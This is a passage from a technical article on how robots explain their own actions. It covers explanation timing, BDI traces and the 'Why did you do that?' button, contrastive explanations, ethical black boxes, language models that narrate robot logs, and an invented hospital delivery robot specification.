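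This was a small study with sessions of about seven minutes, and some participants found it awkward to take turns talking with the robot. At home, people might get used to asking. But a user who notices nothing unusual won't ask, however good the function is. If the care robot brings the wrong pills and they look like the right ones, the woman has no reason to ask why it chose them.

Unprompted explanations avoid this problem, but they can annoy people, and bystanders may hear things that don't concern them. The robot must also guess what the user doesn't understand. Stange and Kopp note that a question shows what the user wants to know.

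Leue and colleagues illustrate both approaches with a traffic management system. It notifies Alice, a passenger in an autonomous vehicle, that her car is changing route because of roadworks, before she has noticed the problem. Bob, who drives an emergency vehicle, can't see a junction clearly and asks the system how to get through it. The system sends him a route, and live pictures so he can check it. Leue and colleagues conclude that a system should be able to adapt the timing of its explanations, but give no rule for choosing between the two approaches.

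Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, propose such a rule, under which the robot should explain an action unprompted if the action is likely to surprise the user. They first surveyed 33 people from several academic institutions about a kitchen robot. In one scenario, the user asks the robot to load the used cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table but first goes to the dishwasher and opens it. Participants rated their surprise on a five-point scale and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each additional point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3. For someone with a 50% chance of wanting an explanation, one more point would raise that chance to about 77%.

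For each action *a*, the algorithm stores a set *N(a)* of the actions that the user expects to follow it. If the robot's next planned action after *a* is not in *N(a)*, the robot explains that action and adds it to the set, so it won't explain the same pair of actions again. If the sets start out empty, the robot explains every pair the first time. To prevent this, a designer can add obvious next actions in advance, such as going through a door after opening it. The robot can also keep separate sets for different people, because the person who ordered the cleaning knows why the robot is driving to the kitchen, but her husband may not.

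Wang and colleagues have run the algorithm only in a simulated household, so nobody knows yet whether users would welcome its explanations. It also relies on the user hearing and remembering each explanation. The published version compares steps only within a single plan, so a robot that switches plans, for example because somebody has blocked its way, could surprise the user without triggering an explanation.

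For most products, it is sensible to give explanations on request and to add unprompted ones for a short list of events that the risk assessment identifies. Level 3 requires only the explanations on request.

### Putting numbers on "recent", "brief" and "immediate"

Leue and colleagues list nine requirements for explainable systems, covering timing, scope, content, presentation and correctness. The list is a useful checklist, but they deliberately kept it abstract. The requirement that explanations be "adaptable in timing", for example, is too vague for any product to fail, so the specification has to supply numbers to test against.

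The manufacturer has to define "recent" by deciding how far back the user can ask. The first version of Pepper's software could explain only what the robot was doing at that moment, and Stange and Kopp report that users also needed to ask about earlier behaviour. A later version added a memory of past events and a way to work out which one a question referred to. People who have been away probably need a longer period. In the study by Wachowiak and colleagues, 36% of the questions about the written reports concerned details of what the robot had done, compared with 16% for the videos. However, a longer period makes it harder to tell which action the user means and requires the robot to keep more data about the household.

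The standard also leaves the manufacturer to decide what counts as one activity and how much detail to give, and designers have complained about this. The survey by Wang and colleagues offers some guidance. Participants rated the usefulness of six explanations of each surprising action, again on a five-point scale. Explanations that gave the key circumstances behind the action scored highest, with an average of 4.38. Adding an unnecessary further step reduced the average to 4.06, and long accounts of the robot's beliefs or intentions scored 3.88 and 3.34. Explanations that mentioned only the action or only the overall goal scored just 1.53 and 1.59. In the dishwasher scenario, then, the robot should mention that the dishwasher is closed, not just that it is going there or tidying up. The ratings came from a small academic group and measure which written explanations people like to read, not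 how well they understand them.

A word limit is the easiest way to define "brief", because anyone can count words. Pepper's first answer was a single short sentence that gave its intention, and it gave the reason only if the user asked for more.

A requirement for an "immediate" explanation needs to define when timing starts and stops, such as at the end of the question and the first word of the answer. The time limit also affects the design of the software. Pepper's software updated the data for a possible explanation whenever the robot began a new action, so it didn't have to reconstruct the reasons for the action after the question. A robot that sends each question to a distant server may meet the limit in the laboratory but exceed it where the network connection is poor, such as in a hospital basement.

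Finally, the specification must state what the robot will withhold. Winfield and colleagues observe that secrecy is often a system's first line of defence, and that some explanations from the robot teddy bear could reveal personal information about its owner. In the standard's medical scenario, an assurance check verifies that the system encrypts patients' information and discloses it only to a limited list of providers. People nearby can overhear a spoken answer, so text on a screen is sometimes safer. When the robot must keep a reason secret, it can decline to give it or describe it in more general terms, but it may not invent a harmless one, because IEEE 7001 requires honesty.

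### An invented specification for a hospital delivery robot

The robot in this example and all its numbers are invented. It carries meals, linen and medicines between wards. It sometimes stops in a corridor because a bed is in its way, it is waiting for a lift, its battery is low, somebody has pressed the emergency stop, or a drawer has not locked. These causes call for different responses. A nurse should move the bed, for instance, but leave the robot alone if it is waiting for the lift. According to the risk assessment, staff who guess the cause wrongly might push a robot that is about to move, or leave a broken one in front of a fire door.

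The manufacturer therefore requires levels 1, 2 and 3 for users. It omits level 4 because the interactive staff guide covers the foreseeable situations, and level 5 because continuous commentary would disturb patients. For accident investigators, it requires level 4 of the 2021 table so that the log contains the reasons the "why" function depends on.

| Choice | Requirement (invented) |
|---|---|
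| Trigger | A "Why?" button on the robot, or a spoken question from within two metres |
| Unprompted explanations | One, after ten seconds of any unplanned stop; on the screen only between 22:00 and 06:00 |
| "Recent" | The current activity and any that began in the last five minutes |
| One activity | A stop, a change of route, a delivery or a refusal to open a drawer |
| "Brief" | At most 25 words, with up to 40 more if the user asks for them |
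| "Immediate" | The answer starts within two seconds in 95 of 100 trials and within four seconds in all of them, with no network connection |
| Accepted questions | What the robot is doing or did, why, why not something else, and how long it will take |
| Declined questions | What-if questions, for which the robot refers people to the staff guide, and questions about feelings |
| Detail | The circumstance that caused the activity and, for a stop, what will end it |
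| Basis | Every cause matches an entry in the trace; if there is no such entry, the robot answers that it doesn't know |
| Withheld from everyone | Patients' names and health details, and camera images |
| Withheld from people without a staff badge | The contents of drawers and any fault in a lock |
| Storage | The robot keeps the entries behind each answer for 30 days |

If a bed is in the way, the robot answers, "I stopped because a bed is blocking the corridor. I will wait two minutes, then take the other route." These 19 words take about eight seconds to speak. A nurse can still ask four minutes later why her delivery was late. If she asks after ten minutes, the robot replies that it can explain only the last five minutes and refers her to the facilities desk, where staff can consult the trace.

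The unlocked drawer is a harder case, because a full explanation would tell a passing visitor that she could open it. The robot tells anyone without a badge, "I stopped because of a fault. A member of staff has to fix it." This answer is true but less specific, and the robot gives it for every fault that staff must repair, because people would soon learn what a special answer for drawers meant. If a nurse holds up her badge, the robot tells her which drawer to push shut.

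To test the function, the hospital can stage each of the five causes 20 times, press the button, count the words and time the answers. Any answer longer than 25 words fails. The hospital should lower the word limit if nurses regularly walk away before the robot has finished speaking, and extend the five-minute limit if many of their questions are about deliveries from a quarter of an hour ago.

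## Explanations derived from recorded goals and plans

In the invented specification for the hospital robot, every cause the robot gives must match an entry in its trace. The most direct way to meet this requirement is to have the robot's software store its goals and plans as separate, named items. The explanation function can then look up the goal behind an action instead of inferring it from the robot's movements.

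In *Explainability and Knowledge Representation in Robotics*, Stulp, Bauer and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) describe explaining a robot's actions from its plan as translation. The plan and the sentence that explains it both consist of symbols, such as "clean" and "panel". A trained neural network has no such symbols to translate because its knowledge is spread across the whole network, so somebody has to interpret it from outside. They conclude that robots shouldn't have to learn what people already know and could give them explicitly.

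### Beliefs, goals and plans

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture is a widely used design with explicit goals. Beliefs are the information a program currently has about itself and its surroundings, and may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals. Intentions are the goals it is pursuing now, usually together with partly completed plans for reaching them. Many programs, including the simulated kitchen robot of Wang and colleagues, adopt every desire as a goal immediately, so their desires and current goals are the same. Despite the psychological terms, a belief in such a program is just a stored statement such as *open(kitchen_door)*.

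The programmer writes a library of plans in advance. Each plan has a trigger, a condition that must hold (the guard) and a list of steps. A care robot might have a plan for fetching water. Its trigger is the new belief that the woman's glass is empty, its guard is that the kitchen door is open, and its steps are to drive to the kitchen, fill a jug and come back. The program repeatedly updates its beliefs from the sensors, looks for plans that fit the latest events and its current beliefs, selects one and carries out the next step. It may switch between several intentions, such as fetching water and monitoring the battery.

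An explanation function can use the structure of behaviour trees as well as that of BDI programs. Behaviour trees are popular in computer games. Their leaves are actions and conditions, and their branching points determine the order. At a "fallback" point, for example, the robot tries one option after another until one succeeds. These trees can become too deep for a short explanation, so Han, Giger and colleagues (2021), in *Building the Foundation of Robot Explanation Generation Using Behavior Trees*, sort the parts of a tree into a goal, subgoals, steps and actions. They tried this on a robot that collects gearbox parts and on a simulated taxi.

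### What the trace must contain, and what it costs

For each action, the explanation function needs a record of which plan the action belonged to, what triggered that plan and which beliefs satisfied its guard at the time. The robot's current beliefs aren't enough, because they may have changed since the action, for example if the kitchen door has closed. A cautious builder might therefore want to save the robot's whole state at every step.

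Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker (2017), in *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs*, measured how much recording slows agents down. They wanted to let programmers find faults by stepping backwards through a run. With each recording method, they ran four agents in the fast-moving computer game Unreal Tournament 3 ten times for a minute, and counted the decision cycles the agents completed.

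| What the trace stores | Decision cycles per minute, four agents together | Storage per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,256 | None |
| Perceptions and messages | 3,266 | 8 MB |
| The same, plus every change in beliefs and goals | 2,974 | 16 MB |
| The same, plus the line of program code behind each step | 2,937 | 21 MB |
| The complete state | 316 | 1,560 MB |

Saving the complete state slowed the agents to a tenth of their normal speed. Saving the changes and the lines of code took only about 10% of their cycles and about a seventy-fifth of the space. This second method produces roughly 5 MB a minute for one agent, so the five minutes that the hospital robot must be able to explain would need 25 MB. A full day of complete states would need more than 500 GB. Camera images would add to both figures.

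Recording only perceptions and messages reduces the overhead further, but it is poorly suited to on-demand explanations. To find out what the agent believed at a given moment, the function has to rerun the program from the start with the recorded perceptions. This took about 2.5 seconds for a one-minute run, which exceeds the hospital robot's usual limit of two seconds, and longer runs would take longer. With recorded changes, the function could go through the whole run in about half a second. Rerunning the program may also produce different behavior, because some agents make random choices.

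A list of the agent's actions is not enough either. If a program adds a belief that the agent already has, nothing changes, and undoing that step later would delete a belief that was there before. In the programming language that Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker used, a goal also disappears once the agent achieves it, without any instruction in the program. They therefore had to build the recording into the interpreter, the software that executes the agent's program.

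A recorder that slows a robot could also change its behaviour. To check this, researchers ran 126 systems that computer science students had written to control simulated robots, almost 23,000 times in all. The same failures occurred with and without recording. The researchers excluded a few extreme cases, which needed more than 500 runs, from the comparison. The simulated environment was rather static, so this result doesn't carry over to a vehicle that has to brake in time, and its manufacturer would have to repeat the test.

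### Using the records meant for accident investigators

IEEE 7001 calls for much of the same material for accident investigators. A manufacturer that supplies level 4 for this group already logs the reasons for the robot's decisions, such as the empty glass that prompted the trip to the kitchen, and so has most of what a "why" function for users needs. Recording those reasons, Winfield and colleagues note, requires access to the control system's internal processes, which the robot's programming interface doesn't normally give, so a hospital can't just buy a recorder and attach it to a finished robot.

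From level 3 upwards, the investigators' log must also follow an existing standard, and in 2021 there was none for robots in general. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) contains a first draft of one. The "ethical black box" is a robot's equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. Its records can hold motor positions, sensor readings, sound clips, camera images, the user's typed commands, and the robot's decisions with the reasons for them. However, the field for decisions and reasons is optional, like nearly all the others, so a robot could satisfy the draft without recording any reasons.

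The draft's introduction suggests that a robot could use the same data to answer "Why did you just do that?" A footnote acknowledges that this conflicts with another design principle, that data should flow only from the robot into the black box so that the box can't affect the robot's operation. The robot would have to read the box to answer questions from it. A manufacturer could avoid the conflict by writing the same entries to a second store for the explanation function.

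The box has a fixed capacity, and new records overwrite the oldest ones. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), a flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's event recorder as little as 30 seconds. Thirty seconds may be enough to reconstruct a collision, but a robot that kept only that much could not tell a nurse who asked four minutes later why her delivery was late.

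### The "Why did you do that?" button

Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, two of the researchers who proposed a "Why did you do that?" button for care robots in 2017, later helped to build one in software. *The "Why did you do that?" Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2020), first presented at a workshop in Montreal in May 2019, adapts the tracing method from 2017, which was meant for programmers, to answer questions from end users. The prototype works with Gwendolen, a programming language for BDI agents.

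The trace records each time the agent creates, selects or changes an intention, finds that a guard holds, selects a plan or carries out an action. It also lists the plans the agent could have selected at each point. Every intention has an identification number, because an agent working on several intentions at once mixes their steps in the trace.

The explanation function applies fixed rules to these entries. In simplified form, the two most important ones are:

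- *why(action a)* = the agent had selected a plan that contains *a*, because *why(that plan)*
- *why(plan p)* = the agent believed that the guard of *p* held, and the event that triggers *p* had occurred

In each case the function searches within the same intention for the most recent matching entry before the one in question. An invented, shortened trace from the care robot illustrates this.

| Step | Intention | Entry |
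|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | New belief from the camera: the glass is empty |
| 2 | 8 | New belief from the battery sensor: the charge is 60% |
| 3 | 7 | Guard holds: the kitchen door is open |
| 4 | 7 | Plan selected: fetch water |
| 5 | 8 | Plan selected: update the battery display |
| 6 | 7 | Action: drive to the kitchen |

When the woman presses the button after step 6, the function searches backwards for a plan in intention 7 that includes driving to the kitchen. It skips step 5, which belongs to intention 8, and finds step 4. It then finds that plan's guard in step 3 and its trigger in step 1. The robot can answer, "I drove to the kitchen because I selected the plan to fetch water, which includes that step. I selected it because your glass was empty and the kitchen door was open."

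She could go on to ask why the robot selected the plan to fetch water, why it believed that the glass was empty, and so on back to the robot's start-up. Koeman and colleagues therefore end the explanation by default once it has given the reason for selecting a plan or creating an intention, and the user can click on an underlined part to find out more. In one of their examples, a robot explains why it lifted some rubble, and the user can click to ask why it believed that it was at position (5, 5). They also leave out the success of the plan's earlier steps, since end users would not generally consider this part of an explanation.

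Even with the cut-off, the care robot's answer has 31 words, six more than the hospital robot's limit. Koeman and colleagues think it is important to mention the selected plan, but a household user would lose little if the robot just named the empty glass. The rules can't single out the glass, because they treat it and the door alike. Both beliefs were necessary for the trip, but only the one about the glass is likely to interest the user.

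The last stage turns the result into ordinary language. A dictionary, which someone has to write for each application, pairs each of the program's expressions with a phrase. For example, it replaces *state(X)* with "the robot is in state X". The software also translates programming symbols, so "+!" becomes "added the goal". A mistake in the dictionary can make an explanation false even if the trace is correct. If an entry translates *battery_low* as "my battery is broken", the robot's explanations will be wrong every time it needs charging. But a tester can read the whole dictionary, whereas no one can check every phrasing in advance if a language model words each answer afresh.

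The button was a prototype, and its evaluation was informal. Koeman and colleagues tried it on a program for an uncrewed aircraft that inspects oil rigs and wind farms and must choose a path between a rig's legs according to the wind and the acceptable risk. They showed sample explanations to the program's developers, who said they would be useful to its users, but did not ask any users. The intended users were also experts in flying such aircraft and inspecting offshore structures, whereas IEEE 7001 defines level 3 for non-experts. Phrases such as "enact route2 with target t2" would mean little to the woman with the care robot.

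### The Green Button Challenge

Robots usually have a red button that stops them in an emergency. At DLR, Stulp and colleagues proposed adding a green one. When someone presses it, the robot must explain aloud what it is doing, and after a second press it must explain why. They held an internal competition to find out how well different ways of programming a robot suit this task. The humanoid robot Rollin' Justin won the competition in January 2020.

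Justin's software uses a planning program to put together a sequence of actions for each goal, rather than choosing from a library of ready-made plans. For every action, the program has a list of preconditions, which must be true beforehand, and a list of effects, which will be true afterwards. An action belongs in the plan because one of its effects is either a precondition of a later action or part of the goal. The explanation function can therefore find the purpose of an action by linking effects to the preconditions they satisfy.

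It creates these links by working backwards from the goal. For each part of the goal, it finds the latest action that achieves that part. It then goes through the plan from the last action to the first, and for each precondition of an action, it finds the latest earlier action that achieves it. Searching backwards matters because an action can undo what an earlier one achieved. Suppose a robot opens a cupboard, closes it and opens it again before taking out a cup. Both openings have the effect "cupboard open", but only the second lets the robot take out the cup, and a backward search finds that one first. If no earlier action achieves a precondition, the precondition was already true at the start.

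Stulp and colleagues demonstrate this in a mock-up of a solar farm on Mars, which they built for experiments with astronauts on the International Space Station. Justin has to clean a solar panel. The plan is to unlock the panel, rotate it, lock it again, grasp a wiper and clean it. If somebody presses the green button while the robot is rotating the panel, it answers that it is rotating Panel 1 clockwise with its right arm. At the second press, it explains that it wants the panel aligned for cleaning, so that it can wipe the panel with its left arm, so that the panel will be clean. At the third press, it answers, "I don't know. Nobody told me."

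That last answer is honest, because somebody gave the robot the goal of a clean panel and nothing in its software explains why anyone would want one. If the robot also recorded who set the goal, it could at least refer the user to that person.

An action often has several effects, and the function must select one to mention. Justin gives the first effect on the list, because the programmers usually put the main one there. An alternative is to select the link that leads furthest ahead in the plan, which would reach the goal in fewer presses. According to Stulp and colleagues, the chain always reaches the goal, because every action in a plan contributes to the goal. This is true only if the planning program never includes a superfluous action.

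Justin explains an action by its purpose, whereas the button of Koeman and colleagues gives the action's trigger. The woman whose care robot has driven to the kitchen might want either answer. "To fetch you some water" tells her what to expect, and "because your glass was empty" lets her check whether the robot was right. A drawback of Justin's method for level 3 is that it explains only the current plan. The planning program assumes that every action has exactly its listed effects. If the panel jams and Justin makes a new plan, the links in the old plan don't explain what it does next. To answer questions about the recent past, a manufacturer would have to store each plan, the time the robot abandoned it and the event that caused this.

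### Explaining why the robot did one thing instead of another

Neither button lets the user ask a contrastive question, which asks why the system did one thing rather than another (the foil). *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives a method for answering such questions that also makes the answers shorter. The method uses a goal-plan tree, a diagram with the main goal at the top, the possible ways of achieving it below, and single actions at the ends of the branches. At some points the agent must follow every branch below, and at others it chooses one.

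In Winikoff's example, an office assistant wants coffee and has three ways to get it. The kitchen has free, low-quality coffee, but the assistant needs a staff card, either its own or a colleague's. Its colleague Ann has decent free coffee in her office, but the assistant can get it only when she is there. A shop sells good but expensive coffee. The assistant takes its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. At the time, it has money and could also have used a colleague's card, but Ann is out.

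The full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" consists of six factors, each of which is a desire, a belief or a preference (Winikoff calls preferences "valuings"). The answer to "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?" includes only two of these factors.

| Factor in the full explanation | Kind | Does it remain? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant wanted kitchen coffee | Desire | No, either card would have served this goal |
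| It had its own card | Belief | Yes |
| A staff card was available | Belief | No, this was necessary for both options |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | No, this only rules out her coffee |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Preference | Yes |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Preference | No, this was an earlier choice |

The algorithm finds these factors by comparing two paths from the top of the tree, one down to the action and one down to the foil. It removes the goals and conditions on both paths, because they can't explain the difference. It keeps the point where the paths separate, because the agent made the relevant choice there. It also leaves out the preconditions of earlier actions. Winikoff reasons that someone who asks about one action rather than an earlier one has presumably found everything up to that point unsurprising.

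If the user doesn't name the foil, the algorithm finds every action the agent could have taken instead, generates the explanation for each, and combines them. This is safe, but the result can be as long as the full explanation. For the assistant's card, the possible foils include going to Ann's office and going to the shop. The comparison with the shop restores all four factors that the table removes, so the user would hear the full explanation again. A designer who wants short answers should therefore let the user name the foil or choose one from a list.

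A wrongly guessed foil can also remove the factor the user wanted to know. Winikoff describes a robot that flips a pancake with a spatula. If the foil is tossing the pancake, the explanation is that the robot has a spatula. But a user asking why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment needs to know that the first side was done. The algorithm removes this factor because it would also have been true if the robot had tossed the pancake.

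To measure how much shorter the explanations become, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees modelled on an existing 22-part tree for a pancake robot. Each tree had at least 20 parts and at most five levels, and each goal had two to five branches. Above the lowest level, a branch had a 50% chance of ending in a single action. For every action in every tree, he compared the number of factors in the full explanation with the number in the contrastive explanation for each possible foil.

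The saving grew with the length of the full explanation. Once the full explanation exceeded ten factors, the median length of the contrastive one stayed roughly the same. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter for two ready-made trees from a programming competition, one for controlling a lift and one for logistics. This suggests that the method would work for robots with many more options than the coffee assistant. However, the test counted factors, not spoken words, and since the algorithm mainly removes factors, some saving was inevitable. The test doesn't show that people understand the shorter explanations better, and when Winikoff presented both versions to people, they didn't consistently prefer the shorter one.

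If an option was available and the agent didn't take it, the algorithm infers that the agent preferred the one it took, which is wrong for some agents. Gwendolen agents, for instance, by default select the first suitable plan in the order in which the programmer wrote them. An assistant of that kind might explain that it prefers its own card, but this would not be faithful if that plan was chosen only because it came first in the file. Winikoff notes that a designer can add explicit values to the tree, such as cost and quality, which give more precise reasons, but they are the true reasons only if the agent uses them to choose.

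*Ex-Plan*, by Davies and Esfandiari, addresses the same problem by linking a contrastive answer to the moment when the foil became impossible. In its main example, a household robot orders five beers online, and its owner asks why it didn't get one from the fridge. The method finds the plan the robot used and the most similar plan that would have included getting a beer from the fridge. It lists the conditions that only the second plan requires, here that there is beer in the fridge. Then it searches the trace backwards for the last event that made this condition false. The robot can therefore also say when it found out that the fridge was empty, which Winikoff's method doesn't report.

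Davies and Esfandiari tested their method on three small simulated examples. They acknowledge that it can't explain a choice between two plans that were both possible unless the software records how it made the choice. A builder can solve this for both their method and Winikoff's by adding an entry to the trace each time the agent selects a plan, giving the rule it used, such as "lowest cost" or "first in the list".

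Their example of a self-driving car shows why it also matters how far back an answer goes. The car turns left at a junction where it usually turns right. It would have turned right only if it had chosen to, and that condition failed. A passenger who asked why it didn't turn right would therefore learn only that it had dropped that choice. She would need to know the preceding event, a warning about heavy traffic on the usual route.

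Explicit plans also help with some questions about actions the robot has not taken. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes an inspection robot in a nuclear waste store. An inspector asks why it can't go to a certain point. The explanation function tries the instruction on the decision-making program, without moving the robot, and finds which condition prevents it. The robot answers that the point is closer to a waste drum than the robot is allowed to go. Programmers would have to modify an ordinary BDI agent to allow such trials, and Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built their design, but this is a plausible route to level 4.

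### Wrong beliefs and learned components

All these methods take the robot's beliefs as given. In the care robot's trace, the chain of reasons ends with the camera. If the woman asks why the robot believed that her glass was empty, the rules of Koeman and colleagues supply only the word "percept", meaning that the belief came from perception. If the glass was full of clear water that the camera failed to detect, the explanation is still faithful, because the belief did cause the trip. It is also of some use, since she can look at the glass and see that the robot was wrong. But she won't learn why it was wrong or whether it will make the same mistake again.

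Luckcuck and colleagues recommend storing the raw sensor data together with the belief that the robot derived from it. If the inspection robot takes a detour because it detected an obstacle, it can then show its operator the image, and she may see that the obstacle was only a shadow. Keeping the images requires more storage and, in a home or hospital, raises the question of who may see them. Under its specification, the hospital robot may not show camera images to anyone, so hospital staff would have to inspect the corridor themselves.

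A picture shows that the robot made a mistake but not how it happened. Stulp and colleagues note that almost all the software robots use to recognise objects relies on learning from data. The trace can record the input image and the output "obstacle", but no guard or plan connects the two for the explanation function to look up. Luckcuck and colleagues therefore confine learned components to narrow tasks such as classifying images and leave the larger decisions to a BDI program. The explanation function can then use the trace to explain why the robot took a detour, but not why it classified the image as an obstacle.

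The trace can also miss actions that don't come from the decision-making program. If a safety circuit stops the wheels when something touches the bumper, the robot's plan is still to drive on. A function that uses only goals and plans will either find no reason for the stop or, worse, give the reason for the last planned action. Luckcuck and colleagues want every part of the system to send its information to the component that produces explanations. At a minimum, the safety circuit should write its own entry in the trace.

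When a learned component chooses the actions itself, the explanation function loses most of the information it draws on. A network that steers a car directly from camera images has no plan library, and a trace of its inputs and outputs shows what it did but not why. Agents built on language models are somewhat easier to follow, because they call software tools one at a time and leave a record of each call. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) uses such records to separate what an agent appears to commit to from what the trace can establish. The record can show that an agent searched for trains before it bought a bus ticket, but not why it chose the bus, because that choice took place inside the model.

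## Explanations from learned controllers and language models

A neural controller is a trained network that turns sensor readings directly into actions. It computes motor commands from a camera image only by multiplying and adding numbers through many layers. If the care robot had such a controller and slowed down in the hall, its computer could save every number in the calculation, but none would be labelled as a goal or a belief, so an explanation function could not look up why the robot slowed down. In *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, a review of how robots explain themselves, Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) conclude that the reasons behind such behaviour are not accessible.

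Saving more data doesn't solve the problem, because a log records the circumstances and what the robot did, but not what it would have done in other circumstances. Marfil and colleagues sort questions by Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's "ladder of causation", whose three rungs are seeing, doing and imagining. "Why did you do this instead of that?" is on the top rung, because the answer depends on what would have happened if things had been different. This is written *P(y<sub>x</sub> | x′, y′)*, the probability that the outcome would have been *y* if *x* had been the case, given that *x′* and *y′* actually occurred. For the care robot, this is the probability that it would have kept its speed in an empty hall, given that somebody was standing there and it slowed down.

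Builders can work around this by using a language model to put the robot's log into words, fitting a simpler model that imitates the controller, or having the model that made the decision write an explanation of it.

### A language model that narrates the log

Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, describe a system that answers questions from the robot's last five minutes of activity and shortens the answer if the user already knows part of it. The version that worked best goes through these steps:

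1. The software takes recent high-level log entries and extracts the root causes and circumstances that the explanation needs.
2. A language model receives this extract, a description of what the robot can do and the user's question. It writes a full explanation in the robot's voice.
3. The software compares the explanation with a stored list of things the user has learned, such as "The robot can be obstructed by obstacles". It converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and keeps the items whose similarity to the explanation exceeds a threshold.
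4. For each item it keeps, the software estimates the probability that the user still remembers it, using the formula *P = e<sup>−λt</sup>*. Here *t* is the time since the user last heard it, and *λ* sets how fast people forget.
5. If the software has found any related items, a second prompt tells the language model to shorten the explanation, in extreme cases to a single sentence. Otherwise the user gets the full explanation.
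6. A separate prompt lists what the user has presumably learned from explanations, and the software adds this to her memory with the date.

If *λ* were 0.03 per day, an invented value, the estimate in step 4 would be 81% after a week and 41% after 30 days, so the robot would give more detail again after a month. The designer can set a different *λ* for particular groups, such as elderly users.

Gebellí and colleagues tested the system for two robots. One patrols the rehabilitation unit of a healthcare facility and sends alerts to the staff's phones, for instance when a patient has fallen or the robot's motor has overheated. Staff can then ask questions such as "Why is the robot blocked?" The other is a humanoid kitchen assistant that hands over objects or puts them in boxes, and has to answer questions such as "Why did you choose the apple instead of the pear?" For each robot, the researchers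 prepared seven topics with three questions each.

The researchers simulated all the questions, so no users took part. Each trial had two questions on different topics and then, after a simulated week or month, a third on either one of those topics or a new one. The researchers ran 70 trials per robot for each of the four combinations of delay and topic, and compared the length of each answer with that of an answer for a user who knew nothing. A good system should shorten answers on known topics and leave the others unchanged. The researchers also tried two simpler versions that write the explanation in a single step. One searches the user's memory with her question, and the other with the log extract. The table gives the average reduction in length for both robots together, at a medium similarity threshold.

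| Text used to search the user's memory | Known topic, one week | New topic, one week | Known topic, one month | New topic, one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's question | 34.8% | 32.4% | 28.6% | 25.2% |
| The log extract | 45.7% | 26.2% | 39.6% | 20.7% |
| The full explanation | 39.0% | 2.5% | 25.8% | 4.3% |

The user's question is a poor guide to what she knows. The answer to "Why didn't you pick the apple?" may be that the apple was out of reach or that the robot didn't see it, and she may have heard of only one of these problems. When the system searched with the full explanation, it almost never cut answers on new topics, but at this threshold it also missed about half of the relevant items in the user's memory.

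The answers are long for level 3. A full explanation averaged 509 characters, or about 85 words. A cut of 39% would still leave about 50 words, and the invented hospital delivery robot may use only 25. The whole process took 3.88 seconds on average with OpenAI's servers and the small model 4o-mini, but the delivery robot must usually start its answer within two seconds and without a network. Software can often start reading out an answer while the model is still writing it, but here the second step can't begin until the first has finished. Using an outside server also sends an extract from the log out of the hospital with every question.

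Gebellí and colleagues read a tenth of the explanations and found that they were truthful and gave the root cause. They had expected this because the extract in step 1 contained only the relevant causes. The test therefore shows that a language model can reword a cause that somebody has already identified, which is much easier than finding one in a raw log. The model that shortens the explanation does not receive the log extract, so it cannot correct an error from the first step.

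With a neural controller, nobody can be certain which log entries explain an action. A care robot's log might show that it detected a person in the hall at 14:03 and slowed down a second later. A language model will readily join the two entries with "because", but if the network was reacting to a reflection on the floor instead, that explanation would be false even though both entries are correct.

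### Storing and searching longer histories

A record of the last five minutes may be enough to explain a robot's most recent activity, but someone who has been out all day will want to ask about the morning. Giving the language model the whole log is the simplest solution, but *Learning to Forget* (2026), a paper on robots that remember and describe their past, reports that the computation required grows rapidly with the length of the history and that performance eventually drops, because a model can use only a limited amount of text at once. The paper's robot instead stores its history as a tree, with summaries above the detailed events. It gradually deletes details based on their age and how relevant a language model judges them to be, and it learns from users' feedback what is relevant to them.

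The same paper accepts delays of minutes, on the grounds that most questions to such a memory concern older events, not what the robot has just done. This is reasonable for "Where did you put my keys on Tuesday?" but not for level 3. A builder who wants both functions should keep the last few minutes in a separate store that the robot can search immediately.

Summaries also lose information. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026) measured this loss using ten households and 2,480 questions for each type of memory, in which the robot had to choose which room to search first.

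| What the robot could use | First room right | Found within three rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Full history of sightings and written notes | 85.6% | 96.6% |
| Full history of sightings only | 85.2% | 95.9% |
| Rooms in order of the latest sighting, without a language model | 82.1% | 95.0% |
| Written notes only, as a store of claims | 77.0% | 86.9% |
| Written notes only, as a "playbook" | 76.0% | 85.3% |

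The notes were of some use, since a robot that wrote them but couldn't read them scored about 20 percentage points lower. But they added nothing measurable to the full history, and a simple list of rooms scored higher than the notes in every household. Part of the list's advantage came from timing, because the robot updated the list after opening each room but wrote its notes only at night. When the researchers updated the list nightly too, it did no better than the store of claims. The questions were about where to look, not why the robot had acted, but an explanation needs the same kind of detail, such as the chair that made the robot turn round, which a summary like "patrolled the ground floor" leaves out.

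A robot can answer questions about its past without writing summaries in advance. ReMEmbR, a 2025 system, lets people ask a mobile robot about hours of its operation, for example where an object is or when an event happened. It retrieves a small part *R* of the whole history *H* and answers the question *Q* from *R* alone, on the assumption that *p(A | R, Q)* is close to *p(A | H, Q)*, where *A* is the answer. If the search misses the relevant moment, this assumption fails, and the language model may give a confident answer based on the wrong part of the history.

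*Industrial ReMEmbR* (2026), a version for fleets of robots, stores no captions and describes a memory only when a question requires it. The language model can then query a vision model about a particular detail, such as whether there was a bucket next to the chair. This suits questions about what was there, but it can mislead on "why" questions, because the vision model may detect a bucket that the robot's own software missed at the time. This is another reason to store the robot's belief together with the image.

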